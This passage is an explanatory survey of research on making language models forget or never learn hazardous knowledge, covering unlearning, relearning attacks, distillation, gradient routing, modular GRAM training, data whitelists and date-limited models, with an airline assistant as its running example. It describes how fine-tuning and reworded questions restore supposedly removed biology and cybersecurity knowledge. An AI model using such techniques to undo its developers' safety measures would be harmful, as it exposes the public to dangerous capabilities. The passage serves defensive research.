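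They ran the test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each part contained 157 questions, so fine-tuning on four parts used only 628. The facts came from a list of dated twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Besides RMU, they tried training the model to predict the forget text badly and training it on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fell by no more than 5%.

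The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score after the fine-tuning divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for every method on facts from pretraining, so most of the knowledge had survived. The figure slightly overstates the recovery because lucky guesses count towards it. For example, if the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is still 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

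Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it was meant to keep, and fine-tuning still restored most of the unlearned dates. Reworded questions can also recover answers that unlearning has supposedly removed.

The results were better for facts that the model had not learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU failed again, but the other two methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to erase. If so, an airline that accidentally fine-tuned its assistant on a passenger's personal details has a better chance of removing them than of removing the assistant's knowledge of chemistry. A method can therefore do well in experiments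 with invented facts and still fail on facts learned in pretraining.

A model that passes the test may still contain the facts, for instance if the unlearning hid each one in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger also point out that the test works only for facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other, and the same is presumably true of a tendency such as rudeness.

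### Why relearning works, and how to slow it down

Fine-tuning on unrelated material can undo unlearning too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Qi and colleagues had needed about as few examples to undo a model's refusals. An airline that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own service transcripts could therefore restore the suppressed chemistry knowledge without intending to or noticing.

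Newer methods do better on ordinary tests but may not be more durable. In *BLADE* (2026), a language model judged how much 3-billion-parameter models still revealed about a small set of facts after unlearning. The new method scored 0.01, where lower is better, and seven others scored between 0.6 and 1.8. But it too did worse when its developers trained the models on the forgotten facts again. This training may have retaught some of the facts, so the result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's test.

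Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an explanation for why retraining easily undoes unlearning. They recorded a model's activations on the text to be forgotten and found the directions in which these vary. A few directions, shared by many passages, account for most of the variation, while many minor directions carry what is specific to each passage. Unlearning mainly changes the shared directions, and retraining on any related text quickly reverses those changes.

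Using a linear approximation of training, they estimate the share of the change along one direction that an attacker reverses in T steps as

1 − exp(−aσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, they have reversed only about 2% of the change along the second.

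Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the large directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning penalty, so that the training acts mostly on the minor ones. They get their best results by combining this with two existing techniques. One turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, much as circuit breakers do. The other removes the large directions from the weight updates, and comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025).

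They applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The exam scores below are percentages, and guessing gives about 25.

| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after relearning | MMLU | Hazardous biology, before and after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 45.5 |
| The two existing techniques | 20.2, then 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 64.8 |
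| The same, with minor directions targeted | 25.9, then 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 64.5 |

After relearning, the RMU model had regained 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing in cybersecurity. The model with all three techniques had regained 20% of the advantage in cybersecurity and 4% in biology, with almost no loss on MMLU. Most of the improvement over RMU came from the two existing techniques. Adding just the new technique to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning by only 0.7 percentage points, from 54.6% to 53.9%.

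Deeb and Roger's negative result therefore no longer applies to the best available methods. But the attacker in this test retrains the model on a set of exam questions, which is far less text than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks for later work.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by using it to show that matching outputs is not enough to delete knowledge. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were almost identical to those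 of the English-only model.

The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the English-only model on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. They also trained a network with random weights to copy the English-only model. That network then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

The difference comes from each network's starting weights. Fine-tuning can stop a bilingual network from producing Korean while barely changing most of the weights that encode it. A newly initialised network has no such weights and learns only what the teacher's outputs convey, which includes very little Korean if the teacher predicts Korean badly.

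A developer who already had a perfectly filtered model would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distillation again made the removal much more durable, and in some cases the students relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered text. In an experiment meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep. The teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on forbidden material, scored 80%. The quality of the teacher mattered, as the student distilled from the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than the others.

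Training a fresh network costs a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, and then repairing the damaged copy by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × a random number.

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. At α = 1, nothing remains of the old weights. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered text, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, whereas filtering requires examining all of it.

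Lee and colleagues then tested a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, distilling on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. Hazardous knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and rival methods achieved a similar balance between slowing that return and preserving the score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation.

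The technique makes more economic sense for developers who distil anyway. Many developers already copy large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning a subject in the large model first would add little to the cost. An airline may well use a distilled model for its rebooking assistant, because the assistant has to answer quickly and cheaply.

### Planning the deletion before training

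Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across the network, which makes it hard to find the right weights to delete afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose in advance which weights will hold that knowledge. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would most improve the predictions. Gradient routing blocks or scales parts of this gradient according to what the text is about, so that text on one subject changes only a chosen part of the network.

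They tested the idea on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The model was meant to forget the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to some layers, steered what the model learned from those stories into the new neurons, then deleted those neurons. A little more training on the other stories repaired the damage caused by the deletion.

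Routing has an advantage over filtering the training data when the labels are incomplete, though filtering seems simpler if a developer can label every document on a subject. The advantage comes from an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment they steered only the word "California" into a single position in a model's activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that position. Similarly, an unlabelled document on a dangerous subject may still change mainly the part of the network that the developer intends to delete. If a filter missed the same document, it would stay in the training data and have its full effect on the model.

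Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

| Text | What the model uses to predict | What the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to forget | Everything | Only the weights set aside for deletion |
| Labelled as something to keep | Everything except those weights | Only the remaining weights |
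| Unlabelled | Everything | Everything |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the part that the developer will delete.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training small models on stories in English and Spanish and then deleting the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

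They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, it contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, including one whose filter had also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But the model with biology removed needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability as an unrestricted one.

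The masked model was also slow to relearn biology. It and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unrestricted model, while a model that had undergone RMU needed 13 million. The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker had to supply about two thirds of that amount to restore the masked model and about a tenth to undo RMU.

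### How GRAM trains removable modules

With either filtering or a single deletable part, a developer gets at most two versions of a model from a training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the second approach by giving each of several subjects its own deletable part. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team is mainly from AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic.

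Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons that processes the text one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small group of neurons beside it for each sensitive subject. The virology module consists of the virology neurons from all the layers. In the main experiment, the core block had 6,400 neurons per layer and each module added 640.

A layer's output is the sum of the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

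output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the subject of the text determines which modules are on and which weights change.

When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module are on and the other modules are off. The virology module always learns from the batch. The rest of the network learns from it with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. If the developer lowers that probability, the core learns less virology, but the model also becomes worse at virology when the module is on.

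General text always updates the core. In one batch out of five, the main experiment also switched on a random module and trained it along with the core. This trains the core to work with or without the modules, so that its general performance doesn't depend on which ones are present.

The developer can deploy the model without virology by deleting the virology module or leaving it switched off, with no further training. With four modules, each on or off, one training run yields 16 configurations. Filtering would need a separate run for each.

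### Three tests of GRAM

Roland and colleagues compare models by a "compute ratio". They measure a model's prediction loss on a subject and find how far through training an ordinary model, trained on everything, reached the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Developers want a ratio near 1 for subjects they keep and a low ratio for subjects they remove.

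Roland and colleagues' first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a 26-million-parameter model with modules for four of the topics. Kept topics had an average ratio of 0.95, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered stories. With only the alien-encounter module on, the ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Both figures are well above zero because a model that can write one kind of children's story can predict much of another. When the researchers increased the number of modules from four to 20, the ratios for kept and deleted topics still differed clearly.

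The second test used real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. It used a fifth of the computing that filtering needed for five configurations.

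Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the deleted subjects. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt, the unlearning method used for comparison, lost most of its effect. But this attack used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with more resources should expect to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

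Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with a model trained on general text only. They then trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. The adapters did about as well as GRAM's modules when the developer used one at a time. GRAM was better when several subjects were turned on together, because combining adapters made the model worse at everything. It was also better when half of the training text had no labels, with a compute ratio on deleted subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Missing labels are normal in real collections of text, so this may be the most useful result.

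For the third test, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, except that the largest GRAM model scored unusually high on the subject it kept, which they attribute to their settings. Larger models fell further behind an unrestricted model on deleted subjects, but they note that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. So a large model with its virology module deleted may know more virology than a small model with nothing deleted.

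Larger models also regained less knowledge when Roland and colleagues fine-tuned them on deleted subjects. They used the same amount of text for every model size, so the larger the model, the weaker the attack was relative to its training. The result doesn't show that an attacker who increased their effort in proportion would do worse against a large model.

All of these comparisons use prediction loss, which generally tracks performance on real tasks, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether a restricted model could, for example, help someone exploit a security flaw. They also did not test the method on models as large as the leading commercial ones, or examine the effect of training a modular model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure that it ever will.

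Entanglement would limit even a perfect method, because some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with ordinary knowledge that nobody can separate them cleanly. The airline's assistant, for example, needs to know about hazardous luggage. Deleting the chemistry module removes that knowledge if it is stored there. If it is stored in the core instead, some of the chemistry behind it probably stays in the model too.

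### One model for many businesses

GRAM's main attraction for the airline is that the developer pays for the training. A developer could train one model with modules for dangerous chemistry, virology and cybersecurity, serve it to the airline with all three off, and give a vetted laboratory the version with the virology module on. A bank and a hotel chain could use the same restricted version as the airline. None of these companies would need to filter any text, and a passenger could not switch a module back on with a prompt. The developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights.

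The developer has to choose the modules before training, however, so GRAM gives the airline only a blacklist. If a year later passengers get the assistant to give good advice on forging passports, and no module covers forgery, the developer can train a new model, fall back on unlearning, or add refusals.

The experiments give little reason to think that GRAM could soon work as a whitelist, with a module for every subject and only travel switched on. Even with 20 modules, the core of the model trained on children's stories still learned from 80% of the text. Roland and colleagues also tried an older design that gives each subject its own block, with no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each block had to learn basic language for itself. An airline's travel module would need a large general core beside it. In the realistic test, that core learned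 from web pages, code and scientific papers, so an assistant without its virology module would still know French history.

A user could also paste in a document on a deleted subject. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. GRAM works much like their method.

Deleting modules can't prevent false refund advice, because the module that holds the fare rules has to stay on. A developer might at least try to route rudeness into a separate module. Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours in a toy program that moved around a grid, where one module learned to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts. Deleting the ghost module steered the program towards the diamonds. Rudeness may be harder to separate, because a rude reply can share almost every word with a polite one, whereas the diamonds and ghosts were different destinations.

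## Experiments that build a model for one job

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all start from a list of subjects to remove. A whitelist instead specifies what the model should learn, and would work only if a model can become good at a job by learning just what the job seems to require.

### A skill that depends on easier skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a puzzle for very small networks. The input is four switches and a string of 64 bits. Each switch stands for a hidden group of four bits. When only one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of its group, meaning whether the group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups together.

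Suppose the numbers of 1s in the four groups are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 7, so the answer is odd. A network that has learned the single groups can already work out that they are odd, even, odd and odd, and only has to combine these four results. Otherwise, it must find the right 16 bits among the 64, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding some of them doesn't help, because even with 15 of the 16, the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even. For a single group of four, there are only 635,376 possible choices.

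Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal parts of the four easy puzzles and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard puzzle, usually within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on only the hard puzzle, the target task, as a whitelist would require. None of these had learned it after two billion examples.

Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the hard puzzle, and they did so more slowly than networks with two. This fits the explanation that one layer computes the parity of each group and the next layer combines the results.

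It is much less clear that real jobs resemble this puzzle. Michaud and colleagues call it fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is also close to a worst case, because a partial solution does no better than guessing. An assistant that half understands fare rules will still get some passengers' tickets right, so training can improve it gradually. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow skill can depend on training on other tasks, but not that rebooking does.

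### Cutting a general model down

A developer could also train a model broadly and then remove whatever the job doesn't need, usually by pruning, which deletes neurons or other parts of the network. Pruning works cleanly only if different skills use different neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity puzzles, then tried to keep only the ability to solve one of them. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the network's average error on the family they wanted to keep, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Even when they had pruned as much as they could while preserving performance on that family, a little retraining often restored some of the ability to solve the other. The amount restored varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

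They had more success when they prepared the network before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted puzzles alone, with an added penalty:

λ × the sum, over all neurons, of √(w₁² + w₂² + …),

where the w's are one neuron's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. The penalty pulls both towards zero equally hard, so a neuron that the wanted task doesn't hold in place shrinks to almost nothing. After this training, they could delete more neurons and could not recover the unwanted puzzles at any level of pruning. This comes close to what the airline would like, since it needs examples of the wanted task only. But the networks were tiny.

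Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. In one test, networks had to recognise even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit-reader reached small sizes with fewer examples than the alternatives, and only pruning could reliably get below 25 neurons. In a second test, on predicting Python code, they pruned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on Python. They compared it with new networks trained either directly on Python files or to copy an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pruned models needed much less data to reach the same accuracy at the same size. They present this as tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model.

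The Python result supports using a general model as the starting point for a specialist, but it doesn't show that the specialist is ignorant of other subjects, because Michaud and colleagues did not measure what else the pruned models could do. They also found that, after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If Llama had a distinct set of neurons for a subject such as French history, the choice of which parts to delete would probably matter more.

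They end by asking whether a general model's ability comes from many separate mechanisms or from a single general algorithm, which their experiments don't settle. If it comes from many mechanisms, a developer could in principle transfer the few that a job needs. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one.

### Choosing text for one task

Experiments on selecting training text look better for the whitelist. In 2024 Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoLoR-Filter*, used two small models to choose text for a larger one. Both small models learned from general text, and one then trained further on a sample of the target, such as books. Each candidate passage x gets the score

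log P(x | model that has seen the target) − log P(x | general model),

and the passages with the highest scores go into training. Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of comparison at Anthropic to find weapons text and throw it out.

When its training text was selected to resemble books, a model with 1.2 billion parameters needed a twenty-fifth as much text to match one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens. When the target was eight question-answering tests, it needed an eleventh as much. Most of a web collection therefore adds little towards a particular goal. But the billion or so tokens selected for books came from the general web, and a passage that resembles a book can be about any subject.

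A team at Apple went further and selected training text for individual tests. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they ranked web documents by similarity to a test's practice questions and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top tenth. The table gives the results for three of their ten tests. In HellaSwag, the model must identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions.

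| Test used to choose the text | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
| All ten tests | 59.9% | 48.9% | 40.4% |

The model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag did best on HellaSwag but scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. This is probably the best evidence that a developer can make a language model competent at one task and poor at others by choosing its training text. The low MMLU score may be partly due to short training, since the model saw 140 billion tokens, about the minimum a model of its size needs to score above chance. The team also did not attack the models to test how easily the missing knowledge could be restored.

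The same study gives two reasons to doubt that a strict whitelist would suit a capable assistant. First, larger models did better with looser filters. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3% for training runs of 10²⁰ operations to 30% for runs a thousand times larger. Even 3% of the study's larger collection, which held 24 trillion tokens, is 720 billion tokens, more than any airline could supply about rebooking. Second, models did worse on tasks that the text had not been chosen for. In a longer training run, the model trained on text chosen for all ten tests led on those ten but averaged 44.2% on 39 others, where a model trained on text chosen for the 39 scored 46.4%. An airline's assistant would face a similar problem, because nobody knows beforehand what passengers will ask.

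A developer with too little text can train on it more than once. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models for ten passes on the best tenth of a web collection, and these beat models trained for one pass on the whole collection. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorising. Repeated text was still less useful than new text. Their 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.523 on a set of 22 tasks after ten passes, compared with 0.550 for the same amount of text of equal quality without repeats. With too little distinct text, repetition did worse than a single pass over the unfiltered collection. The filter selected for quality, not subject, so the best tenth still covered a broad range of subjects.

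### Why specialist models still learn from general text

Bloomberg's analysts had collected financial documents for forty years, which gave the company an unusually good chance to build a model from specialist text alone. But when it trained a 50-billion-parameter model for finance, described in *BloombergGPT* (2023), it mixed in general text. Bloomberg argued that general models could not replace specialised ones. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) called the effectiveness of general models in finance an open question. In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent system in any domain was a general one, and that most models sold as specialists were general models with extra fine-tuning.

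Controlled experiments also suggest that it helps to keep some general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compares two ways of preparing small models for programming or mathematics. Adding specialist text to the general mixture worked better than switching to specialist text entirely, even for a model with only one intended use.

The data-curation company DatologyAI found one reason for this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Its researchers took 300 million tokens each of chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some models on general text alone, then fine-tuned them on the specialist text. For others, they also mixed the specialist text into pretraining, as 1% to 5% of the tokens. The second method gave better results in all three subjects. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one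 with 3 billion that was trained on the specialist text only in fine-tuning. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the smaller model closed only 23% of the gap.

General text seems to have kept the models from memorising the specialist text. During fine-tuning on specialist text alone, performance on new examples began to fall after about five passes. A model that had already been trained on the same text 33 times in pretraining, mixed with general text, overfitted less than one that had not. A model trained only on service transcripts and fare rules would have no general text mixed in.

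Early mixing costs more than fine-tuning an existing model, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. DatologyAI estimates that the saving covers the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use. Nik Kale put a normal support exchange at 200 to 300 tokens, so a trillion tokens is between three and five billion conversations. A developer that serves many businesses might handle that many, but a single airline would not.

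Developers may be able to share some of the training between specialist models. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) studies training one general model, then copying it and training each copy on a different subject. The shared stage teaches things that every copy needs, such as grammar, and the aim is to show that a small amount of it is enough. Specialists would then be cheaper to train, but none would be a pure whitelist, since each starts from the same general knowledge.

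### Models that stop at a past date

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. Historians want models that write as people did at the time, and economists want forecasts that don't rely on hindsight. These models are the closest thing to a large-scale whitelist. The whitelist is very broad, since it admits nearly everything printed before the date, but researchers can use the models to measure how completely they lack the knowledge they were meant to lack and how much ability they lose as a result.

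*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a second model trained on modern web pages with the same design and amount of computing. The two did similarly well in basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on questions testing knowledge. Dropping questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

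In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from text printed between 1700 and 1913 and compared several models on school science and everyday scenes.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easy science questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
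| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

On these tests, talkie is about as good as a 2019 model an eighth of its size. Much of the shortfall comes from the quality of the training text and from the tests. Scanning software garbles words in old books, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from text typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The wording of the tests also favours modern models. When Luo and colleagues had the everyday scenes rewritten in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3's fell from 66% to 54%.

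A date limit harms a model much less when clean text is plentiful. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, trained on text ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens and was competitive with other open models of its size. Having too little good text seems to hurt a model more than the limit itself. A rebooking whitelist would be clean but far smaller than any of these collections.

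Although talkie specialises in the past, it was not the best source on it. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6% on knowledge when it wrote its own answers, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 94.4%. Talkie did better than both on human ratings of authenticity, and its base version led when the researchers compared only the probabilities that models gave to ready-made answers. The general models are much stronger overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, but it is the one a buyer would make.

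### How complete the ignorance is

Some later knowledge got into every one of these collections that anyone examined closely. Levine and colleagues filtered their text with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie still contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

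Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking models about historical events. By a lenient standard, the leakiest version of TypewriterLM answered correctly on about 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and talkie on about 0.9%. These figures are low partly because the models have poor recall. By the same standard, TypewriterLM answered correctly on only 20% of the events before its cutoff and talkie on 53%, so the training text may contain later facts that don't appear in the answers. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared.

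Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, had similar trouble with 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He searched for modern vocabulary, later dates and later spelling, and checked documents against archive records. Afterwards, later text from one of his two sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection, or roughly 9 to 90 megabytes out of about 23 gigabytes. The catalogue's date field had not flagged any of the modern lending copies he found by other means. A date is also an easier criterion than "needed for rebooking", because in principle every document has one correct date.

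Testing whether a model lacks knowledge is also difficult. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Some of the models had learned only from earlier text, so they could not have known the outcome. They still scored up to 0.64 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1, because strong growth is more likely on some dates and in some eras. A restricted model that beats chance on a chemistry exam may likewise be making sensible guesses, so it is fairer to compare it with a model that certainly never learned the subject.

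Later training can also reintroduce material that the whitelist excluded. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies during fine-tuning, and a smaller version of talkie began to answer in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by limiting the fine-tuning replies to words from the old source passages and a short list of function words. An airline that used a general model to write training conversations for its assistant would face the same problem.

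Talkie could use what was in its prompt even when it had almost no training in the subject. Levine and colleagues showed it examples of programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its cutoff, and let it try each new problem up to 100 times. It solved a few very simple ones. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Reversing a cipher is very different from reversing courtesy, but talkie still produced the opposite of what it had been shown. A whitelist would have to prevent that kind of step.

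The models also picked up the attitudes in the old texts. Kocur warns that his models reproduce antisemitic statements, and Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can be offensive. Leaving out a century of later writing removed many facts but did not prevent offensive output.

### Writing the airline's whitelist

Suppose a passenger writes to an airline's assistant: "My mother died last night and I have to be in Lyon before the funeral on Thursday, but it's a public holiday and my son's passport runs out on Friday." The assistant has to infer that the passenger wants an earlier flight for two people. It needs to know where Lyon is, which nearby airports could serve instead, and how the public holiday could affect trains from those airports. It also needs to know the passport rules, which may decide whether the son can travel. Even if its reply is correct, opening with the change fee would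 be terrible service.

None of this is strictly about rebooking, and a developer who started with timetables and fare rules would have to keep adding topics. Other passengers mention strikes, insulin, pregnancy, custody disputes, wheelchair batteries or a missed exam. Some write in poor English, or sarcastically. If the holiday is the fourteenth of July, the model might even need some French history. Each of these requires only a little knowledge, but the texts that contain it cover much more. For example, an encyclopedia article on lithium batteries includes the reasons airlines worry about them, along with a good deal of their chemistry.

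After enough additions, the whitelist resembles ordinary pretraining text with a few subjects missing, which is what a blacklist produces. The experiments suggest that this version is the most likely to work, because specialist models did better when their training data included general text, and larger models did better with looser filters. The developer might still leave out a lot, such as most advanced science. Nobody has tested how much could be left out before an assistant like the airline's began to misunderstand its passengers.

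### When a small model or an ordinary program is enough

Much of the airline's work doesn't require understanding what people say. A passenger who wants the evening flight instead of the morning one can enter a booking reference and pick from a list. An ordinary program can look up the fare rules, show the price and issue the ticket. The program contains no information about chemistry, and it can't produce an insult unless an employee has typed it in. It can still give a wrong answer about a refund, but only because of a mistake in its rules or data, which the airline can find and correct.

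A small specialist model can handle tasks with few possible outputs. The airline might want a model that sorts incoming messages into changes, refunds, baggage and everything else. Such a model can't explain nerve agents, whatever it has learned, because it can only output four labels. It may not need much general training text either. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) found in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* that pretraining on a small specialised collection can give a model useful internal representations of text. They mention filtering toxic comments on a new forum as a possible use. Small models can also be cheap to train. Kocur trained his three Polish models, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104.

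Narrow training also suits jobs that have plenty of their own data and little to do with ordinary language. Examples include self-driving cars and the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied.

The airline could combine these tools, using the form for simple changes, the small model to sort written messages, and a general model or a member of staff to answer the messages that need a conversation. The general model would still contain knowledge of chemistry, so it would need the protections that the airline wanted to replace with a whitelist. But if it only drafted replies for staff to approve, an employee would see any insult a passenger got it to write before the reply was sent.

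## Experiments that try to remove bad conduct rather than facts

Filtering a model's training data can remove much of its knowledge of a technical subject such as virology, but bad conduct has proved harder to remove. An airline that keeps a general model for its conversations might therefore fail to make the model more polite by dropping rude text. In some experiments, models that had seen bad conduct in training were easier to keep well behaved than models that had not.

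### Removing the examples behind a habit

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove habits that a model picks up in fine-tuning. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, after pretraining and mid-training. Mid-training is a later stage that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant.

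They picked seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from its starting point:

- using bold type
- giving both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
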